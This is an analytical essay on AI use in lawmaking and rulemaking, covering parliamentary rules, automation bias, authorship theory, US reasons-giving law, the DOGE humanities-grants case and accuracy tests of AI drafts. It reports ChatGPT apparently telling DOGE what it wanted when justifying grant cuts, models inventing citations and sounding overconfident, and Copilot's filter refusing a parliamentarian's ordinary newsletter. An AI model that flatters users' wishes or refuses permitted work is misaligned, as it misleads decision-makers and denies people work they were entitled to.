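Parliament still had to correct the error itself. The amending act, the Riigikogu's *Hasartmängumaksu seaduse muutmise seadus* (2026), deletes one word. Members passed it on 10 February, but it took effect only on 1 March, after the casinos had gone untaxed for two months. By then, operators had donated about €497,000, according to ERR News' *Casinos voluntarily pay €500,000 in donations after tax error*. That is about an eighth of the roughly €4 million the state lost.

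### Rules on AI in parliaments and agencies

Rules that confine AI to a supporting role vary in force. The US Congress has internal policies, which The Washington Post obtained for an article that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. The European Parliament imposes a binding duty on staff and was preparing guidelines for members in November 2026, according to TechCentral.ie. A European Commission spokesperson described the Commission's limits to Politico in 2025, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană, bănuită că foloseşte ChatGPT pentru a răspunde europarlamentarilor*. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation has published advice for regulators, *Responsible AI in Action* (2026).

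| Who | May use AI for | Limits and duties | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House offices | Official work, including drafting, with Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude | No sensitive data, deepfakes, personnel decisions or finalising of legislation | How much people must change an AI draft |
| US Senate offices | Official work with Copilot, ChatGPT or Gemini | Few chamber-wide rules; the Senate encourages offices to write their own | Most everyday uses |
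| House drafting office | Comparing bills with current law; a staff group is testing Copilot | Reported ban on other commercial AI | What members and lobbyists send in |
| European Parliament staff | Their work, with commercial tools for less sensitive tasks | Must disclose AI use | What members do |
| Members of the European Parliament | Speeches and amendments | No disclosure duty yet; planned guidelines call for disclosure, confidentiality and checking | Whether the guidelines will bind them |
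| European Commission staff | Internal tasks, such as finding earlier answers to members' questions | No reproducing AI output in public documents, above all binding ones | How outsiders could detect a breach |
| New Zealand regulators | Searching, summarising and drafting | Authorised people make decisions that affect rights | How far AI may help interpret the law |

The House's ban on using AI to finalise legislation comes closest to the middle position, but it still allows AI to write a bill as long as a person works on it last. An aide who had Claude write the whole text and then changed a few words might well comply.

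In theory, House staff who break the rules could lose access to AI, lose their jobs, or even face fines and prison. The Washington Post's reporters found nobody who knew of a case in which either chamber had formally disciplined anyone, and most staff said they did not know the rules. Enforcement largely depends on staff reporting their colleagues or themselves. In June 2026 an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a reply from Claude, including a time stamp, into the summary of an amendment to the defence bill. This broke no House rule, and without the time stamp people might never have noticed. Senator Elissa Slotkin has set stricter rules for her office. They bar AI from producing final products such as floor speeches and allow unannounced spot checks.

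The House restricts AI use most tightly for the people best qualified to check a bill. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the Comparative Print Suite, told Politico it was "a complete incongruency" that members and interest groups can write with AI while the House's own drafters can't use commercial tools. The ban isn't total. The drafters' office testified to Congress that a group of its staff is evaluating Copilot, with the House's authorisation, for tasks such as legal research. But the drafters still have to deal with everyone else's AI text, and one adviser to the office says fixing it takes them longer than writing a bill from scratch.

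The European Parliament's rules are similarly uneven, since staff must disclose their use of AI but the members who propose amendments need not. Officials have seen a surge in AI-written amendments, some of which cite laws that do not exist. Alessandro Chiocchetti, the parliament's secretary-general, described a member who took legal advice from ChatGPT. The advice was wrong, and the parliament's lawyers spent two days proving it, according to AGI's *Metsola mette in guardia gli eurodeputati* (2026).

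Ascher's principle would have ruled out using that advice, but the member had little reason to follow it, since asking ChatGPT took almost no time and the lawyers did the checking. A parliament that lets individuals decide how much to check will therefore get too much unverified text, unless the people who submit it also have to check it. Chiocchetti's planned guidelines ask everyone to verify AI output before passing it on. To make such rules binding on members, the parliament may have to amend its rules of procedure.

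The House of Commons can't easily measure its own use of AI. Staff in its Public Bill Office, who help individual members with bills and amendments, have access to Copilot Chat. A parliamentary answer of April 2026, also headed *Legislative drafting*, says that nobody records whether or when they use it. The member who presents the bill takes responsibility for the text.

New Zealand's guidance is close to Ascher's approach. It tells regulators to begin with tasks where staff can easily check the output and mistakes are unlikely to do harm. It also reserves legal interpretation for people, yet one of its case studies describes an assistant that helps conservation officials "find and interpret" statutory requirements. The assistant cites official documents, so officials can read those and interpret the requirements themselves, but an official who reads only the assistant's explanation has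 largely left the interpretation to the AI.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Amendment and legislative text similarity assessment tool* describes a model procedure for grouping similar texts. A specialist in legislative documents chooses the texts, the software groups them, and the specialist reviews the groups and can change the settings and run it again. This is more specific than a general call for human oversight because it specifies who reviews what and when. However, it only describes good practice, and each parliament has to decide whether to require it.

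### When reviewers stop checking

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny, threatens the middle position because that position relies on people to catch AI's mistakes. Ascher warns that polished, confident writing encourages reviewers to defer to it, even when they have time to check. The Ministry for Regulation says that people grow used to a system's output and start to approve it with little checking. It advises regulators to examine how reviewers work as well as what the AI produces.

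More accurate AI could make this worse. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one summary out of 200. A reviewer who reads two summaries each working day would come across one about every five months, and few people would stay alert for that long.

Fewer mistakes can get through even when review is less careful, if the model makes fewer to begin with. In an invented example, a weak model makes a mistake in 10 per cent of summaries and wary reviewers catch nine out of ten, so 1 per cent of summaries go out with a mistake. If a better model makes a mistake in 0.5 per cent and complacent reviewers catch only one in five, 0.4 per cent go out with a mistake. Automation bias is therefore a reason to measure how many mistakes remain at the end of the whole process, but it does not by itself show that people would do better without AI.

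Ascher suggests asking the model the same question in several ways and showing reviewers the prompts so they can spot leading questions. If the answers differ, the reviewer knows to look harder. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, since all the answers come from one model and may repeat the same error from its training data. An agency could also plant known mistakes in some documents and count how many its reviewers catch.

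People also defer to each other. Estonia's gambling bill went past ministry lawyers, parliamentary staff, committee members and the president's office before it became law. Ascher similarly points out that senior officials in offices generally have always had to rely on fallible subordinates. People probably stay more attentive when AI checks a finished human draft than when it writes the draft, because somebody has already had to think through the text. But drafters may become less careful if they expect the software to catch their mistakes, and may take no warning as proof that the text is sound.

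### Whether a list of options steers the decision

Another objection would hold even if everything the AI wrote were true. People choose from the options in front of them, so whoever draws up the list influences the choice. In the British example of fizzy pineapple drinks, suppose an AI system offers the minister a ban on sales or an annual sales report. The minister makes the decision and picks the report, but would have picked a warning label if the system had listed it.

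Congress already uses AI for this kind of selection. An aide told The Washington Post that a subcommittee had used it to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. Members can invite others, but they may never think of an expert the AI left out. Stokel-Walker makes a similar point about tools that sort responses to public consultations, arguing that once officials use them for important decisions, the method of filtering becomes part of the decision.

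Human advisers also leave things out and have their own political views, but a minister can consult advisers with different backgrounds, who will tend to overlook different things. If hundreds of offices use the same few models, they may all overlook the same option. The companies that supply the models also limit what they can be used for. Copilot refuses to criticise politicians or parties for House staff, and Davies reports that its filter for political content stopped a British member of parliament from using it to write a newsletter.

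Ascher recommends telling models to present competing schools of thought and to raise objections before they reach a conclusion. That should produce a broader list of options, but it can't show that the list is complete. Ascher's own principle counts against relying on AI here, because an official can judge each listed option fairly easily but has to think through the whole problem to discover what is missing, much as the lawyer had to search all the precedents.

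Officials can avoid most of the difficulty by writing their own list first and then asking AI to add to it. They can assess each addition on its merits, and if the AI misses something, they are no worse off than if they hadn't used it. This saves less time than starting from the AI's list, because the officials still have to do their own thinking.

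## The case for keeping the writing of law in human hands

Many worries about AI drafting are about mistakes, and better models would resolve them. Some critics would object even to a flawless draft. The law professor Jeremy Christiansen imagined a "Congress.ai" that makes laws without consulting anyone, and argued that its laws would not be valid because law is "an ordinance of reason, not the outputs of 1s and 0s".

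In *AI and The Ordinance of Reason*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren reply that pens and paper can't reason either, yet nobody thinks this makes written laws invalid. They see AI as another way of recording human reasoning. They illustrate this with code from a program they built to predict Supreme Court decisions, for which they had to decide what makes a brief persuasive, including its emotional tone. The comparison with pens and paper suits that program better than a language model, whose developers don't choose most of what it learns from its training text. The three concede that the reasoning behind an AI-written law would belong largely to unelected people at companies such as OpenAI.

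### Whether a law needs someone to mean it

The objection can be tested on a real case, Porto Alegre's ordinance on water meters. Rabanos and Spaić recount in *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) that Ramiro Rosário typed a 49-word prompt, ChatGPT returned a complete bill within seconds, and Rosário made no substantial changes to it.

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known reason for doubting that such a text could be law. As Rabanos and Spaić present his theory, an authority makes law only by an act that expresses its intention to make that law, and anyone interpreting legislation must look for what the lawmakers intended. Richard Ekins applies a theory of conversation to statutes, so that a statute's meaning depends on what the legislature, as the speaker, intends its audience to understand. Rabanos and Spaić argue that language models have no intentions. If so, nobody meant anything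 by ChatGPT's choice of words, and a judge looking for the intention behind a clause would find little more than Rosário's prompt.

Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, doubts that a large assembly has a shared intention behind its words. Its members disagree, and the text may be the only thing they have agreed on. Suppose three members vote separately on a ban, an exemption and a fine. One wants the ban and the exemption, another wants the ban and the fine, and the third wants the exemption and the fine. Each provision passes by two votes to one, and all three become law even though no member wanted the whole package.

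The Italian philosopher Francesca Poggi argues that legislators do share a minimal intention, which is to take part in a procedure and accept its result as law. Porto Alegre's councillors had that intention when they voted, even though they didn't know where the text had come from. Raz's condition may require little more, because an intention to make a particular text count as law would satisfy it. On that reading, legislators meet the condition by voting for a bill, regardless of who or what wrote it.

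Rabanos and Spaić go further and conclude that a language model's output can count as law if it functions as law, even if nobody wrote a prompt. In their thought experiment, a tribe finds a book of rules and agrees at a meeting to live by it. The chief uses it to settle disputes, and children read it to learn how to behave. Then someone tells the tribe that it has no law, having discovered that a thousand cats produced the text by jumping on typewriters while a person collected whatever made sense.

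The tribe does seem to have law. But because the tribe held a meeting, the story shows only that rules can be law without an intentional writer, not that they can be law without people who decide to adopt them. Rabanos and Spaić also leave open whether people *should* accept AI-written law. They note that a legal system could require human authorship for a text to be valid, much as legislatures already require a vote.

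Intention matters more when a judge has to interpret an unclear clause. Some judges look only at the words, so it makes no difference to them if AI wrote the clause. Others consult committee reports and explanatory notes to find out what the legislature wanted. If AI wrote those too, they are poor evidence of what any legislator had in mind. AI has written this kind of material before, as when an aide to Representative Luna pasted an amendment summary from Claude.

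### Human ghostwriters and AI

Legislators already vote for text that counsel, aides, lobbyists and federal agencies have written. According to Walker (2017), in *Legislating in the Shadows*, agencies draft the bills that an administration sends to Congress and confidentially help congressional staff with theirs. Outsiders also write for agencies. *Public Laws and Private Lawmakers* (2016) names two lawyers, a scientist and an environmental group as having crafted the policy in the Clean Power Plan, a major regulation on power station emissions. If a vote or an official's signature turns text from these sources into law, it is hard to see why it could not do the same for a model's text.

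A legislator can ask a human drafter why a clause says "may" and not "must", and the drafter can remember. A language model will also give an answer, often a good one, but it generates that answer afresh, and it may not match what led the model to choose the word. A committee can summon a human drafter to testify, and an employer can dismiss one who hid a favour in a bill. Legislative counsel also have professional duties. US law, for example, requires the House's drafters to be impartial.

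These differences matter much less when the drafter is a lobbyist, who can explain a clause but may have good reason not to, and who owes loyalty to a client. A legislator may lose very little by replacing a lobbyist's draft with a model's, but loses a good deal by no longer consulting legislative counsel.

### Writing as part of deciding

Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, argues in *Ghostwriting the Government* (2025) that ghostwriting can be wrong whether a person or an AI does it, so the use of human ghostwriters does not make AI ghostwriting harmless. In her view, some decision-makers have a duty to reason, and they may fail in that duty if they leave the writing to someone else, because writing and thinking are so closely related. She therefore considers the usual safeguard, human review of the AI's output, insufficient wherever such a duty exists.

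Suppose an official decides to exempt small bakeries from a food-safety rule because testing is expensive. While writing the justification, the official looks up the figures and finds that small bakeries cause most of the illness the rule is meant to prevent. The official must then answer that point or drop the exemption. If a model writes the justification instead, it may produce a reasonable paragraph about costs, and a reviewer who checks that paragraph for errors will find none.

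A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, likewise argues that writing out a defence of a rule can create enough discomfort to change an official's mind, even when the agency has already decided. It suggests that this may not happen if AI writes even the first draft. The post also reports an opposing view: some scholars think agencies become so attached to their proposals that they don't sincerely consider public comments anyway. How often writing changes a decision is an empirical question, and the post calls the evidence on agencies' stubbornness unclear.

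AI could also improve officials' thinking. The official in the bakery example could ask a model for the strongest objection to the exemption and might get the illness figures within a minute, whereas a colleague might have kept quiet. People also think when they read and argue, and few agency heads write their own rules.

When junior staff write the justification, somebody at the agency has worked through the reasons and can take a problem to their superiors. If a model writes it and staff only proofread, there may be nobody who has done this. That seems to me the most important difference between the two kinds of ghostwriter, but it doesn't apply when staff work out the reasons themselves and have a model tidy the prose.

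The argument also applies less directly to statutes. American courts do not generally require Congress to explain its laws, so a member who votes for an AI-written bill without reading it breaks no legal duty to reason. Critics would have to say that members owe voters some thought before voting, a duty that would also apply to bills written by people.

### Reasons from someone who can answer for them

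A law binds people whether or not they agree with it, so they can reasonably ask why it exists. They need to ask someone who stands to lose something if the answer is bad. Voters can't remove a model from office, even if it can write an excellent answer.

Rules can make whoever adopts a law answer for its text, but they don't ensure that this person can explain it, since people can sign documents they don't understand. In 2023, Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold used ChatGPT to help draft a bill regulating AI. One section assigned any errors to the bill's human authors and not to the language model, as Rabanos and Spaić report. The House of Commons likewise holds the member who presents a bill responsible for its text.

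People may not mind AI being involved as much as critics expect. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots* describes an experiment in which 2,246 people in Kenya each read four short court cases. In one, a man breaks the rules by riding a motorcycle taxi into a shopping mall to stop a violent attack. Some participants read that a legal researcher had done the research guiding the court, and others that "a special computer program" had. They rated the decisions no less legitimate when the research came from the program. The court still made every decision, so the result supports AI as an assistant more than as an author. The paper also cites growing evidence that people prefer a human to an algorithm for decisions such as hiring and university admissions.

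### The duty to give reasons in US law

US agencies have a legal duty to explain their decisions. Courts can strike down a regulation that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the Supreme Court set out what that means in its 1983 *State Farm* decision. The federal road safety agency had repealed a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Court ruled against the repeal, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

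Under *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant data and satisfactorily explain its actions. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, quotes the mistakes that can invalidate a rule. The agency may have relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or ignored an important aspect of the problem. Its explanation may contradict the evidence, or be too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion.

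Courts also judge an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted, and do not let its lawyers supply better ones later. Those reasons must be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it wanted to ask about citizenship in the census to help enforce voting rights. The Supreme Court found this explanation contrived.

The time it takes to write reasons also limits how many rules an agency can change. Final rules often run to hundreds of pages. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that President Trump set up in 2025, proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations and promised to save 93 per cent of the working hours, according to another post on Notice & Comment. Saving that much time would remove the limit, even if every explanation were sound. The Transportation Department's plan to produce draft rules in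 20 minutes would have a similar effect.

### ChatGPT's reasons for ending humanities grants

A federal court has already examined government decisions for which ChatGPT wrote reasons, though the case concerned grants rather than a regulation. In April 2025, DOGE ended more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) describes how DOGE chose them.

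The endowment's staff had rated grants by their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, then looked for more grants to end among those the staff had marked as unconnected. He gave ChatGPT a short description of each project, asked whether the project related "at all to DEI", and requested an explanation in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. Its explanation mentioned waste management and ended with "#DEI".

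Judge Colleen McMahon wrote that it would not be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred what the DOGE employees wanted and supplied reasons to match. Human staff can also tell their superiors what they want to hear, but in this case the staff had reviewed the same grants and found no connection.

Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, tried to save some of the grants, but DOGE employees sent the termination notices anyway, with his name typed at the bottom. He did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons for the cuts, and when later shown examples, he agreed that some made no sense. One version of the notice told recipients that the endowment was redirecting its funding to further the president's agenda. A scholar who wanted to know why a project had lost its money thus had a form letter bearing the name of someone who had not made the decision, while ChatGPT's explanation remained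 in a spreadsheet.

The government argued in court that ChatGPT's answers had merely provided context. Judge McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results. She called the classifications "the Government's own for constitutional purposes", as quoted in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026). The ruling supports the view that whoever adopts a text becomes its author, and it means officials can't adopt an AI's reasons and then blame the AI for them.

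McMahon found that the terminations violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Those grounds do not settle whether reasons written by AI can satisfy *State Farm*, but *State Farm* did figure in an earlier dispute over evidence. The government had produced 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none revealed the use of AI. McMahon held that the court could not assess the government's explanation without seeing what the decision-makers had relied on. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the material on ChatGPT.

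### How a court might treat an AI-written justification

Suppose a transport secretary decides in March to repeal a rule on truck brakes. In April a language model writes a 200-page justification, which staff proofread. The department publishes the proposal and has the model summarise and answer the public comments. It issues the final repeal in September, and a road safety group sues.

The group might first complain that the reasons came after the choice. That complaint alone would probably fail, because the department published its reasons with the repeal, and the ban on late reasons applies to reasons an agency offers after it has acted. In the census case, the Supreme Court also saw nothing improper in an official taking office with policy preferences and working with staff lawyers to find legal support for them, and the model has done much the same work as those lawyers.

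The court would then examine the reasons. If the model cited a nonexistent study or omitted data on brake failures, the repeal could fail under *State Farm*, just as it could if a person had made the mistake. If the analysis is sound, the group needs another argument.

The group could try to show that the reasons were not genuine. Perhaps the secretary wanted to help a manufacturer and told the model to find a safety argument. A prompt usually leaves a written record, which a conversation with an aide might not. Ascher says evidence as blunt as DOGE's exchange with ChatGPT is extremely rare in constitutional cases. But the group might struggle to get the prompts. Courts normally presume that officials have acted properly, and the department would probably argue that the prompts were part of its internal deliberations, which agencies can often withhold.

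The group's most ambitious argument would be that an agency that only proofreads a model's text has not done the reasoning the law requires. Agencies have to consider the relevant factors and respond to comments, and they may not fully prejudge important questions. Ascher thinks a court could reasonably hold that an agency fails in these duties if it rubber-stamps a model's output, but in February 2026 called the argument untested. The argument has some support in older cases on computer modelling, in which courts insisted that "ultimate responsibility for the policy decision remains with the agency rather than the computer". Because it would apply however good the text was, it is the closest legal equivalent of Dooling's view.

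Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the US trade union federation, told a panel that courts look for a rational connection between the evidence, the agency's reasoning and its decision, but that nobody may know how an advanced AI system reached its result (Government Executive, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, 2026). That would matter a great deal if the model had chosen to repeal the brake rule. It matters less when the secretary chose and the model only wrote the explanation, because judges can't observe an official's private reasoning either, and they can still test the written explanation against the evidence.

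I expect a factual error or an embarrassing prompt would endanger the repeal more than AI's having written the justification. Even if the group won, the court would usually send the matter back to the department, which could readopt the repeal once its officials had worked through the reasons themselves.

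## How accurate AI-written drafts are, and what checking them costs

Congressional aides and interest groups now send AI-written bills to the House's drafting office, so its lawyers are well placed to judge them. Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. According to The Next Web, the officials described small mistakes that could have large effects.

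Wade Ballou, the office's former head, said AI has trouble determining whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. For a household that pays 22 per cent tax on its last dollars of income, a $1,000 deduction cuts its tax bill by $220, while a $1,000 credit cuts it by the full $1,000. A household that owes no tax gets nothing from an ordinary credit but could still receive a grant.

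Another interviewee gave the example of a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states, which looks correct but could exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a federal programme. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, called wrong citations "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system".

Recollections like these show that the mistakes happen, but not how often. Drafts that cause trouble are easier to remember, and one aide told Politico that people who use AI tend to keep quiet about it, so colleagues could mistake a good AI draft for a person's work.

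The claim that fixing an AI draft takes longer than writing the bill from scratch also comes from a single adviser to the office. Warren Burke, the current legislative counsel, testified more cautiously in March 2026 that text from outside the office often takes significantly longer to review and revise, whether a person or a computer wrote it.

If human outsiders cause the same trouble, part of the problem may be when the text arrives. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes the older process under Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the post-war period. Members discussed a policy in outline, and Hussey then questioned the committee's staff about its consequences and the alternatives before anyone wrote clauses. In the mid-1990s the House tax committee began to require legislative text before members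 met to settle a bill, so the text could be written before the policy was decided.

A chatbot's draft contains answers to many of the questions Hussey would have asked, but the aide who requested it may not have chosen any of them. Counsel has to find out which answers the aide wants and rewrite the clauses that don't match.

### Why requests rose by 72 per cent, or by 5.7 per cent

AI could also burden the office by producing more drafts. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, reported that requests in the first 60 days of the new Congress were 72 per cent higher than in the same period of the previous one. In March 2026 Burke reported a rise of only 5.7 per cent over the first 13 months. Both figures can be right if requests rose much less, or fell, after the first 60 days.

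| Period | Previous Congress | Current Congress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| Rest of the first 13 months | 18,708 | 17,616 | −5.8% |
| All 13 months | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |

If the office counted requests the same way both times, it had a rush at the start and then slightly fewer requests than before. One wouldn't expect that pattern if AI were the main cause, since AI tools improved and spread throughout 2025. The number of bills was also growing long before ChatGPT appeared in the last weeks of 2022. House members introduced 6,536 bills in the 2015–16 Congress and 9,709 in the 2021–22 Congress, a rise of 49 per cent.

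AI may still have affected the office's workload despite the modest total, because neither figure shows how many requests came with AI-written text, and a request counts once whether it takes an hour or a week. If aides who used to send a paragraph describing an idea now send 20 pages from Claude, the office could have much more work without receiving more requests. Burke said in March 2026 that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", which is a forecast. To measure AI's effect, the office would have to note which requests arrive with AI text and log the hours each one takes.

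### Tests on summaries and explanatory notes

Several institutions have tested AI more systematically, mostly on text that explains a bill. The Congressional Research Service, which has a backlog of bill summaries, got the worst result. Over two years it tried six models on about 1,000 bills. Fewer than 3 per cent of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). Legis1, a congressional news service, puts the number of summaries at 3,000, which means fewer than 90 passed.

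This is a serious result for anyone who thinks summarising is the safe use of AI. But the pass rate measures how many summaries were ready to use, and one that isn't ready can still save work. A summary with one misleading phrase fails, just like one that misreads the whole bill, although an analyst could fix the phrase in a minute. The pass rate would also be more informative alongside the rate for analysts' own first drafts.

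The service has since looked for smaller jobs to give AI. Its director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration that staff had broken summarising into separate steps. One of the first is to identify the bills going to the House floor, so that analysts can start with those. Donfried thinks AI could be very helpful with that, and an analyst could check its list against the floor schedule.

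New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, also got better results from smaller tasks. It tested whether a language model could write a first draft of an explanatory note, which tells readers what each clause of a bill is meant to do. The trial covered only bills that amend existing law. Apolitical, a network for public servants, explains in a case study written with help from AI that the drafter has to work through each change in these bills against the act it alters.

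Ordinary software read the documents' structure, and the language model wrote only the summaries. The contractor's own account, Catalyst's *NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting with AI*, says submitting a whole bill at once produced notes that still needed a lot of human work. More specific instructions helped with simple amendments but not enough with long, complex bills. The method worked for every type of bill only after Catalyst had the model process each clause separately.

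Short pieces are also easier to check, because the checker can compare each note with a single clause. The drawback is that clauses affect each other. Suppose clause 3 of a bill redefines "vehicle" to include bicycles, and clause 40 raises parking fines for vehicles. If the software gives the model only clause 40, the note will not mention that cyclists now have to pay the fines.

Catalyst compared models with between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The larger models generally drafted better, but they cost more to run and their mistakes were harder to catch. Catalyst worried that drafters would trust them too much, so it let drafters compare several versions of a note. It also gave an 8-billion-parameter model extra training on 200 examples of New Zealand legislation, to get better notes at a lower cost.

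The finding about larger models complicates the argument for waiting until AI improves. A better draft has fewer mistakes to correct, but a reviewer may need just as long to find the ones that remain.

The trial did not measure whether the tool saved time. Andy Neale, a deputy chief executive at the office, has suggested that halving the time it takes to write a note would count as success. In the Ministry for Regulation's *AI in action*, a set of videos from a March 2026 event, Neale says the office paid a fixed $25,000 for each of five trials and is developing this tool for regular use. Another trial tested a tool for checking plain language, but staff realised that other drafting rules were more important to check, so the office is turning it into a tool for reviewing quality.

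### Confident analysis and generous marks

The Baroni Center (2025) at George Mason University used ChatGPT and Grok for a much larger job: analysing the FoRGED Act, a senator's bill to overhaul how the US military buys equipment. People had already written the bill, so this tested research rather than drafting. The team prepared ten questions about each of the 283 provisions that the bill would repeal and four about each of 30 recommendations, for a total of 2,950 prompts.

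A panel of procurement experts, including Senate committee staff, then reviewed the results. The analysis wrongly stated that a competition provision in the bill would put mergers under more scrutiny. One panellist called the work incomplete because it didn't establish whether the bill would definitively change the law on buying commercial products, a policy that has been reversed repeatedly over the years. Panellists also objected that the AI had relied on press releases and sounded authoritative on questions it had too little information to answer. The Baroni Center thought that this lack of caveats might be a bigger problem than the lack of sources.

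The panel did find some of the analysis useful. It liked a discussion of giving provisions an expiry date, which was the AI's idea, and one member said that getting background research in minutes would have saved a lot of time on a recent study. The pilot provides no error rate because the panel gave comments rather than scores.

The team's sample prompt limited the answer to 500 words. If the 2,950 answers averaged half that length, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 49 hours to read them, without checking any claims.

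Another AI can score the drafts to avoid all that reading. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models descriptions of 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked for the most likely official justification of each. Each model answered five times per proposal, which produced 450 texts. An AI judge scored each text from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the real justification.

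Two GPT-5 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 4.6 for overall closeness, while three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.45 for covering the right arguments but only 4.09 for getting the facts right. It often made the right sort of argument but supported it with invented article numbers or wrong dates. Proposals that carried out European Union directives or changed procedures were the easiest to justify, and unusual political ones, such as a proposal to earmark money for a particular religious institution, were the hardest.

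The scores are less impressive than they look. The AI judge never gave a score below 3 out of 5, and it gave one Llama model exactly 4 for argument coverage 97 per cent of the time. Longer texts tended to score higher, and the three highest-scoring models wrote roughly twice as much as the others. An AI judge that doesn't know Romanian law well may also reward false but plausible citations.

The models also had to infer the sponsors' reasons for each law, which an aide would normally provide. Their poor results on the religious earmark are therefore weak evidence of how they would perform with proper instructions. But those results show that a model asked for reasons will supply some even when nobody has given it the real ones.

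### Older tests and newer models

None of these tests used a model from the second half of 2026. The Romanian study used models from 2024 and 2025, several of them small, and the New Zealand trial began in about early 2025. The Congressional Research Service's test ran for two years before the director described it in June 2026, so some of its models may have been even older.

The drafting office in Jersey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, asked versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and May 2024 to write an invented law on commercial baking. The office's *Artificial Intelligence and legislation* found the drafting "nowhere near rigorous enough for workable legislation". Developers have replaced those models several times since, so this finding is little evidence of how well a current model would draft a law.

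More recent tests of general ability suggest that some of the old weaknesses remain, though their severity varies widely between models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have admitted that it didn't know. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports a rate of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

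These percentages apply only to questions that the model failed to answer correctly. Suppose two models each get 90 out of 100 questions right. Of the remaining ten, the model with a rate of 59 per cent would answer about six falsely and decline to answer about four, while the model with a rate of 4 per cent would decline to answer almost all of them. The second model is much easier for a drafting office to work with, because staff know which questions they still have to research. Access to a legal database should reduce false citations from either model.

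Consistency matters too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every repeated attempt and every close variant of a question, the average fell to 86 per cent. The models would probably be more consistent on ordinary legal text, because most of the mistakes involved interpreting images, which few bills contain, and the researchers had built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong.

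Even rare errors add up over a long bill. Suppose a bill has 200 citations, dates and definitions, and the model gets each one right with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 are right is *r*²⁰⁰, which is 13 per cent if *r* is 99 per cent and 82 per cent if *r* is 99.9 per cent. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true figures would differ, but a model that almost always gets a single item right can still produce bills that usually contain an error.

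The Congressional Research Service may produce better evidence. It plans to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Copilot in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The service would learn more if it recorded how long analysts took to correct each summary, as well as how many summaries passed.

### The cost of a draft

An error rate alone can't show whether AI saves work. The full cost of a draft also depends on how long people spend on it and what happens if they miss something:

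cost = *W* + *V* + *pH*

Here *W* is the time spent writing the draft, including time spent on instructions, and *V* is the time spent checking and correcting it. The last term is the expected harm, where *p* is the chance that a serious mistake gets past the checkers and *H* is the harm it would do, also measured in hours. All these terms apply to human drafts too.

In the invented example below, an aide wants a short bill, and a serious mistake would take 100 hours of other people's time to fix. The chance of missing such a mistake is 2 per cent in the first and third rows, 3 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the last.

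| How the bill is drafted | Aide's hours | Counsel's hours | Expected harm, in hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aide explains the idea; counsel writes and checks the bill | 2 | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| Aide explains the idea; counsel drafts with AI and checks | 2 | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Aide sends an AI draft; counsel repairs it | 0.5 | 16 | 2 | 18.5 |
| Aide sends an AI draft; counsel only formats it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 21 |

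AI saves time in the second row, where counsel knows what the aide wants and can judge the draft against it. It cuts the work by five hours but raises the chance of a serious mistake by one percentage point, so it stops being worthwhile if such a mistake would be worse than losing 500 hours of work. If using AI made counsel no more likely to miss a mistake, it would save time however serious the mistake might be.

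In the third row, the aide saves an hour and a half and counsel loses four hours. The aide sees only the first column, so they have every reason to do it again. The adviser to the House's drafting office described this pattern. A survey that asked aides whether AI saves them time would not detect counsel's lost hours.

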